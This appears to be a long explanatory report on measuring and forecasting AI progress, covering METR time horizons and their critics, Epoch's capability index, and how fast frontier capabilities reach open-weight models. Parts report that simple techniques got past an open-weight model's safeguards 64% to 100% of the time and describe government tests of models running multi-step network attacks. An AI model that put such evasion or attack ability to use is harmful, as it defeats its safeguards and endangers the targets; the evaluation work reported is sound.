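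The shape of future growth is also uncertain. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the results from METR's current suite. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives the example of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which changing the assumed rate at which growth speeds up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

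Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, whereas Barry's alternatives at most doubled them. Kwa concedes that the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought". METR fits each model's curve with only two parameters, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. Planners should therefore treat the published 80% figures as rough.

### Beyond software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested whether the trend holds in other fields. Kwa and Vincent Cheng collected published scores on nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks take people. For the many benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, they used the average slope from METR's own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

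| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | measured from driving data | about 20 months |

No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap, or 5.6 doublings, since that many doublings take about 23 months at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may have come from clumsy tools. The paper introducing one computer-use benchmark reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures sampled. Better tools might close some of the gap quickly.

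The time-horizon measure did not work in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results, its score would fall below 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long. A video's length is only weakly related to how hard a question about it is. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. In such cases, METR suggests reporting the percentage score instead of a time horizon.

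The evidence for similar growth rates is weaker than the number of benchmarks suggests. Kwa set the times for one mathematics benchmark by attempting 28 problems himself and adjusting for the four he got wrong. He based the times for a programming benchmark on how long such problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

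Later work has cast more doubt on applying the measure broadly. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. If so, much office work may have no meaningful horizon to forecast. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found horizons useful for ranking models on a set of programming-based problems. It describes them as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of human baseline and the kinds of problem included.

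### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay edited for the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that readers should disregard the chart altogether. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that their solutions may have leaked into training data, and he also objects to how METR measured the time humans take to complete them.

Witkin's argument about realism relies on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. For example, few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and none involves working with other agents. No model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. METR's main counter-evidence is that models improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks.

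To check for leaks, Witkin traced 35 of the 46 families that made up most of the original suite's longer tasks. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks, so AI models may have seen these in training. Barry's test on the newer suite partly addresses this worry, since most models' 50% horizons barely changed without the public tasks. It can't rule out that developers trained on very similar tasks. Kwa himself says any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so benchmarks tend to overstate performance on real work.

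METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and timed about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that most testers therefore earned more by working slowly. He also points out that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This might partly explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, because time spent on instructions does not make a task harder for AI.

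Witkin argues that such errors may affect long tasks more than short ones, because experts could hardly do a very short task much faster but might finish a long one in a fraction of the recorded time. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower and growth slower, contrary to the common defence that the errors affect all tasks alike and leave the doubling time unchanged.

METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay. Kwa's January note answers critics in general without naming Witkin. He accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers, that the error bars are wide, and that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. He stands by the long-run slope, arguing that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. He also relays his colleague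 Tom Cunningham's concern that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because it had not timed people on most of the longer tasks.

A rough calculation supports Kwa on the slope. Suppose Witkin is right and the recorded times are accurate for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. The range from one minute to 16 hours would shrink from 9.9 doublings to 6.6, and the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 197. That is a serious correction, but horizons would still grow more than threefold a year.

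Readers on Transformer's site made a similar point to Witkin, and one cited the comparison across fields. He replied that those benchmarks have the same flaws, often including guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that the leading labs train heavily for all of them. In his view, the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, which he says everyone already knew, but not of how fast it is improving. He is right that the benchmarks don't independently confirm the trend. But his objections don't show that the errors are large enough to make the rate unknowable, and the re-analyses that tested particular errors found moderate effects.

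### Using the curve in a plan

The curve supports a range of forecast dates for work that resembles METR's tasks. Suppose a software company needs an agent with eight times the present frontier horizon, which is three doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 to seven months, the wait is between 11 and 21 months. If the estimate of the present horizon could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the range widens to between six and 29 months. The company could plan for the middle of that range and decide in advance what it would do if the agent arrived near either end.

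The curve doesn't help much in deciding which of two similar models to buy. Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, because the error bars are much wider than that.

The time-horizon trend also doesn't measure how much better AI has become in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, and the range from 2 to 30 minutes is a clear example. The savings from using an agent need not follow its horizon either. Kwa notes that an agent with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but each failure would probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

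For work outside software, such as accounting or customer service, the company has to find the starting level itself by running agents on a sample of its own jobs. It should also check whether agents fail more often on the jobs that take its staff longer. If they don't, it can track the share of jobs agents complete each year and leave the time horizon out of the plan.

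## Combined benchmark scores as a measure of general capability

METR's time horizon comes from one suite of mostly software tasks. Other benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general reasoning, but each is informative for only a short time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Two of the hardest recent tests lasted about that long or less. One was ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

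The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the top level of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch runs, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A three-year plan that used Tier 4 as its indicator would have needed a new one after 14 months.

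A test is also uninformative when it is too hard. In March, a frontier model and a much weaker one both scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so the test barely distinguished them.

### How Epoch joins the tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item-response theory, the exam-design method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

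expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here, C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function used in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

METR measures difficulty in advance by timing how long people take to complete tasks. Epoch has no such measurement and estimates C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

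The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch compares ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, frontier models would take 11 months to make that gain on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

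### Two tests and three models

Suppose models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a new one. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. Each score in brackets is a prediction for a test the model did not take.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | (5%) | 130 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 150 |
| C | (95%) | 73% | 170 |

A score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 27% has log-odds of about −1. With a slope of 0.1, one unit of log-odds corresponds to 10 points of capability. On the old test, A is therefore 10 points below the difficulty and B is 10 points above it, so B is 20 points ahead of A. On the new test, B is 10 points below the difficulty and C is 10 points above it, so C is 20 points ahead of B. C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although the two have no test in common.

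B links the two tests. If A is set at 130 and B at 150, the old test has a difficulty of 140 and the new one 160. On the old test alone, progress would seem to slow, with a gain of 46 percentage points from A to B and only 22 from B to C.

The example assumes that the slopes are known. If the new test's slope were 0.2, B would be five points below the test's difficulty and C five points above, so C's capability would be 160 instead of 170. One linking model isn't enough to determine which slope is right. A fourth model that scored 50% on the old test would help, because it should score 12% on the new test if the slope is 0.1 and 5% if it is 0.2. Epoch's estimates therefore depend on many models having taken several of the same tests.

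The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch's first version of the scale. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though its score is 15% higher.

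Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a simpler combined score called the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on a fixed list of tests. *AI #173* (2026) mentions that the company has upgraded the index. An average is easy to check and works well for comparing models on sale today, but changing the list makes new scores incomparable with old ones. If the new test replaced the old one in the example, B's score would fall from 73% to 27% with no change in the model. The company can retest current models on the new list, but not models their makers have withdrawn. The ECI is better suited to long trends because it can keep the old scores.

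### How precise the scores are

Epoch gives a range for each score. For instance, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5 in September 2026, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of about three points either way equals two to three months of progress at the recent pace.

In November Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

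This method can't use perfect scores directly, because 100% on a logistic curve would mean infinite capability. Epoch therefore counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.2, that score alone would put a model 35 points above the test's difficulty, while a cut-off of 99.99% would put it 46 points above. Results on other tests lower the estimate, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off still matters. It will matter more as more tests saturate.

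Epoch also re-estimates every model's score when new results come in, so old scores can change. Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models, which found an average gap of eight points, used data that gave Meta's Muse Spark an ECI of 155.1. The September data gives it 152.6. A plan that quotes an ECI score should record the date of the data.

Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It can do less about developers who train models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Because a model that excels in one specialty may get a low general score, Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These may be more useful than the general index to a planner interested in one kind of work.

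### The trend since 2024

Frontier models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by about six points a year. Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, each of which had the highest score when it was released. The table compares some of these models, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2, with that trend.

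| Model | Released | ECI | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6 |

None of the 13 models was much more than two points from the line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169 in September, when the line was between 165 and 166. Fable 5.2 beat that record by five points on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score within about a week.

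Fable 5.2 scored six points above the trend line, or about five months of progress, so in November it reached a level that the line would reach in April 2027. This is good evidence that the frontier in November was higher than the earlier trend implied, but much weaker evidence that progress has become faster. Bogaart and colleagues also caution against concluding that progress has become faster from "just one data point."

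Part of the jump could be chance. Epoch's 90% range for a new frontier model on that date was about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at its upper edge. Even if the trend hadn't changed, one new frontier model in 20 should score above such a range. The comparison also uses scores from the new method and a trend fitted under the old one, which could account for about a point of the jump.

The choice of benchmarks could explain another part. Lewis points out that if Epoch adds many hard coding tests, a model that is especially good at coding will rise above the earlier trend even if its other abilities have improved at the usual rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score makes a fluke in one company's model less likely, but the choice of benchmarks could still have raised both scores, because Epoch uses the same collection for both models.

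The next few months should help distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. If no model has scored above 174 by mid-April 2027, when the trend line reaches that score, the most natural reading will be that one improvement came early. If the next few records are again above the line, by large and growing margins, the growth rate has probably changed.

A high score also does not mean that a model can replace an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the group's own work tasks. None met the group's standard for employees.

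### Converting points into time horizons

An ECI score means little to someone planning work, who may want to convert it into hours. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 130 days. On METR's January 2026 suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023.

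The agreement is less close for individual models. The table starts from one model's measured horizon and uses the five-point rule to predict another's.

| From | To | ECI gain | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 24 | 1 h 48 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 7 h | 12 h |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 50 h | about 40 h |

The first two predictions are too low by a factor of nearly two, and the third is slightly too high. The result also depends on the starting point. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the rule would predict 84 hours for GPT-6 Astra, twice the reported horizon of one working week. METR's figures are at least this uncertain at the top of its range, so some of the error may come from the horizon estimates.

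An error of a factor of two is one doubling, or about four months. By the same rule, Fable 5.2's extra five points would give it a horizon of about 80 hours, with an error range of 40 to 160 hours. The rule is accurate enough to check whether a claimed horizon is plausible, but too rough for choosing between models. Epoch described the ratio as it stood at launch, and it may not stay at five points.

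### Whether the points are equal in size

How fast AI appears to be improving depends on the measure. The ECI rises in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, but Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend with the vertical axis stretched differently. In his view, equal steps on either axis do not represent equal gains in capability.

The size of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the measure. In the figures Lewis uses, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. If capability grows in proportion to hours, this single upgrade added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. On the ECI, it added five points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

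Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI points. Lewis objects to the claim that the scale is linear, because the size of an ECI point comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compares the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that the two fit the data about equally well.

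The choice of curve changes the measured size of an improvement, particularly near the top of a test. If the improvement from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, going from 88% to 98% is almost two units on the logistic curve but less than half a unit on the straight line.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the broad shape of the chart stays much the same with a different curve. Ranking the models gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with their ECI scores. He objects more to Epoch's assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, with only its position and steepness varying. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all share a shape. If they don't, the scores can still rank the models, but the distances between them mean little.

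The benchmarks may have changed at the same time as the models in 2024, when progress appeared to accelerate. Epoch AI first estimated that, in April 2024, the ECI's growth rose from about eight to about 15 points a year, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Around then, researchers also began to publish many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

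METR's suite similarly joins single actions lasting seconds to longer tasks made of many steps. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of finishing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Because small improvements compound this way, steady progress could appear to speed up once models reach the longer tasks. If Lewis is right, the two measures share a distortion, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

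Some evidence supports Epoch AI. Its formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which is meant to prevent steeper tests from exaggerating progress. Lewis accepts that the formula may have handled the change correctly, and that old tests may look shallow only because few of the models tested had scores in their middle range. Epoch AI also looked for the speed-up in other measures, and found it in the ECI, the time horizons and a combined mathematics score, but not in WeirdML. Lewis considers this loosely consistent with his theory, since WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope.

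Forecasters often don't need ECI points to be equal units. Stretching the scale so that the distance from 160 to 170 counted double would not change the date on which each model reached its level. A planner who has found that a certain job needs a model with an ECI of about 180 can estimate when the frontier will get there without knowing how much more capable 180 is than 170. The forecast does assume that a linear trend in ECI points will stay linear, and 21 months of past records give that assumption reasonable but limited support.

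The reply doesn't justify the claim that AI progress doubled in speed in 2024, because that claim compares distances on different parts of the scale. Refitting the index with only the older benchmarks would be a fairer test, but many of those are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions in their own terms where possible. For cyber risk, he suggests looking at recorded incidents and insurance premiums as well as test scores.

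## How fast a capability spreads to other labs and to open-weight models

Time horizons and ECI scores describe the frontier, which may be a single model from one company. Planners also need to know when other developers will reach the same level. While only one company has a capability, it controls who can use it through its decisions on release, price and region. When several companies sell it, a customer who loses one supplier can switch to another. Once an open-weight model has it, nobody can withdraw it from an organisation that has a copy and can run it.

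Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By September, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete cyberattacks on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Withholding Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start of about five months. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

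A lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the first model from another group to reach it. Published estimates of the open-weight lag range from about two to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

### How other developers catch up

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open-weight developers use several methods to stay within months of the frontier.

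One way a capability spreads is through parallel research. Labs often pursue similar ideas, and once one lab succeeds, the others know the idea works. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times higher.

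Published methods also spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Methods spread to the leading labs as well, since they read DeepSeek's papers.

Nobody seems to have measured how much capability spreads when staff change employers. People move in both directions between leading and smaller labs. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so these moves may help the leading labs more than the labs behind them.

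Distillation is the route most likely to favour developers that are behind. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. (Strictly, the term means a technique that needs access to the stronger model's internals, but most people now use it for both.) Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

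Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) of distilling Claude. Google has a similar complaint about someone who sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. Results on MATH (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) for smaller models distilled from R1 show why the size of the saving is hard to state.

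| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept nearly all of R1's ability on mathematics problems but lost much of it on science questions. Someone who looked only at the MATH benchmark would conclude that distillation had almost closed the gap. Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model, which its maker can restrict, and it doesn't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that reasoning models need. Epoch AI doubts that all these routes together make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

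The last route is making models smaller and cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A capability therefore tends to reach other leading labs first, then large open-weight models, then models that run on an office computer.

### Points and months

The gap between open-weight and closed models can mean either of two things:

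point gap on a date = best closed score − best open-weight score

lag at a level = date the first open-weight model reached it − date the first closed model reached it

The time lag and the point gap can both be calculated from the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, then the strongest open-weight model in the data, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the ECI. The first closed model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days (about five months) earlier. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, about six points higher.

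The two results agree well. If both groups improve at the same steady rate, the point gap equals that rate times the lag, so a five-month lag at 14 points a year gives a gap of 5.8 points.

However, a small change in a single model's score can change its estimated lag considerably. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, the first closed model above it would have been GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. With a score two points higher, it would have been matched to GPT-5.2, and the lag would have been just over four months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 is wider than two points in both directions.

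Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. These two figures don't match well, because eight points is almost seven months of progress at the usual pace. The reason may be that the lag was measured on the day an open-weight model came out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows every day until the next open-weight release, and closed models released in the meantime widen the point gap too. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and raised the gap from six points to almost eight.

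The lag is also backward-looking, because it measures the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model has just matched. Planners usually want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both in July 2026. It estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. But if their existing trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from April to match Mythos Preview, because that model was such a large step forward.

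### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates of the open-weight lag are as follows.

| Measured on | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| ECI | May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity tests | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

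The first two results are Epoch AI's, and a change of method or one late release could explain the small rise between them. The furniture result comes from a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photos of three IKEA builds, so the sample is narrow. For the cybersecurity result, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built for that field. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

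The public and private figures come from Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*. For each benchmark, they set a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each level and the first open-weight model doing so. They collected about 110 of these lags and found that they were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

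This method tends to give longer lags than comparing the best models directly. If an open-weight model jumps from 20% to 46% on a test, it passes several levels at once, and each can count towards the average, including some that closed models passed long ago. A direct comparison uses only the highest level, which closed models reached most recently.

The difference between public and private tests needs another explanation, because the method was the same for both. Ihle and colleagues suspect that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, or on very similar ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in its tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which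 models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling at 100%, the gap on PortBench is almost five times the gap on SWE-bench Verified.

The lag measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat overestimated. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped closed models reach some levels early. But Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag on real work is probably even longer, because the large closed labs have more business customers to learn from.

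GLM-5.2 is a good check on all this because several groups measured it. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026.

| Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
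| Simulated attacks on a whole network | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The same model was two to almost seven months behind, depending on the test. The developer's own comparison gave the shortest lag, and the longest task gave the longest lag. The Intelligence Index figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The two cybersecurity figures, for tasks and networks, come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

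A company that wants an open-weight model for short, well-defined programming jobs could reasonably assume a lag of about four months. For long or unusual work, seven to ten months is a safer assumption.

### Long agent tasks

Few groups have tested open-weight models on long agent tasks, although such tasks matter most to anyone who wants to delegate whole jobs. METR measured a version of Kimi K2 in November 2025. A commenter on the article by Ihle and colleagues gives its time horizon as 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. On the ECI, the same Kimi model was less than seven months behind.

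AISI has the best evidence on how fast capabilities spread, though only for cyberattacks. It built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed a bigger contrast between short tasks and the long attack. It matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's 70 short tasks but did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that had never been at the frontier in this field.

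AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. Only the second problem would probably also affect bookkeeping or software work.

By the end of the year, open-weight models were much more capable but still about as far behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model at this level and concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

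Moonshot published a model that matched Mythos Preview's successor, at least on these tasks, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. The forecast by scaling01 was almost nine months, with a range that began at seven, but it was about general ability, and the AISI tests cover only hacking.

### The position in December 2026

The most recent general comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the day the first closed model with at least the same score went on sale.

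On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The best American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. It scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. An organisation that is not allowed to use Chinese models therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three. The French company Mistral also has a new open-weight model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, which The Next Web reported on in October, but Raschka does not give a lag for it.

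Kimi K3.1 Pro looks even closer to the frontier on other indexes. It scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of that index in July, and that Moonshot's models are particularly good at these. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index, compared with three months in Raschka's data and around five on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro follows the same pattern, three months is closer to the low end of the range for its true lag than to the middle.

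Extrapolating the lag has not worked well. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days for that same date. In yaroslavvb's data, the lag was almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026.

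SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* offers an explanation for such swings. The gap widens when closed labs introduce a new kind of model and narrows as others learn to build it. A straight line fitted to a narrowing phase will therefore predict that open models will overtake closed ones, but the next new kind of model will widen the gap before that happens. Planners are better off using a range of past lags than extrapolating a trend from them.

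### Lags between the leading closed labs

The leading closed labs follow one another much more closely. The table uses ECI scores to show how long the second or third lab took to match a level that another lab had reached first.

| First to the level | ECI | Matched by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 days |
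| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 166 | Gemini 4 Argon | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about a week |

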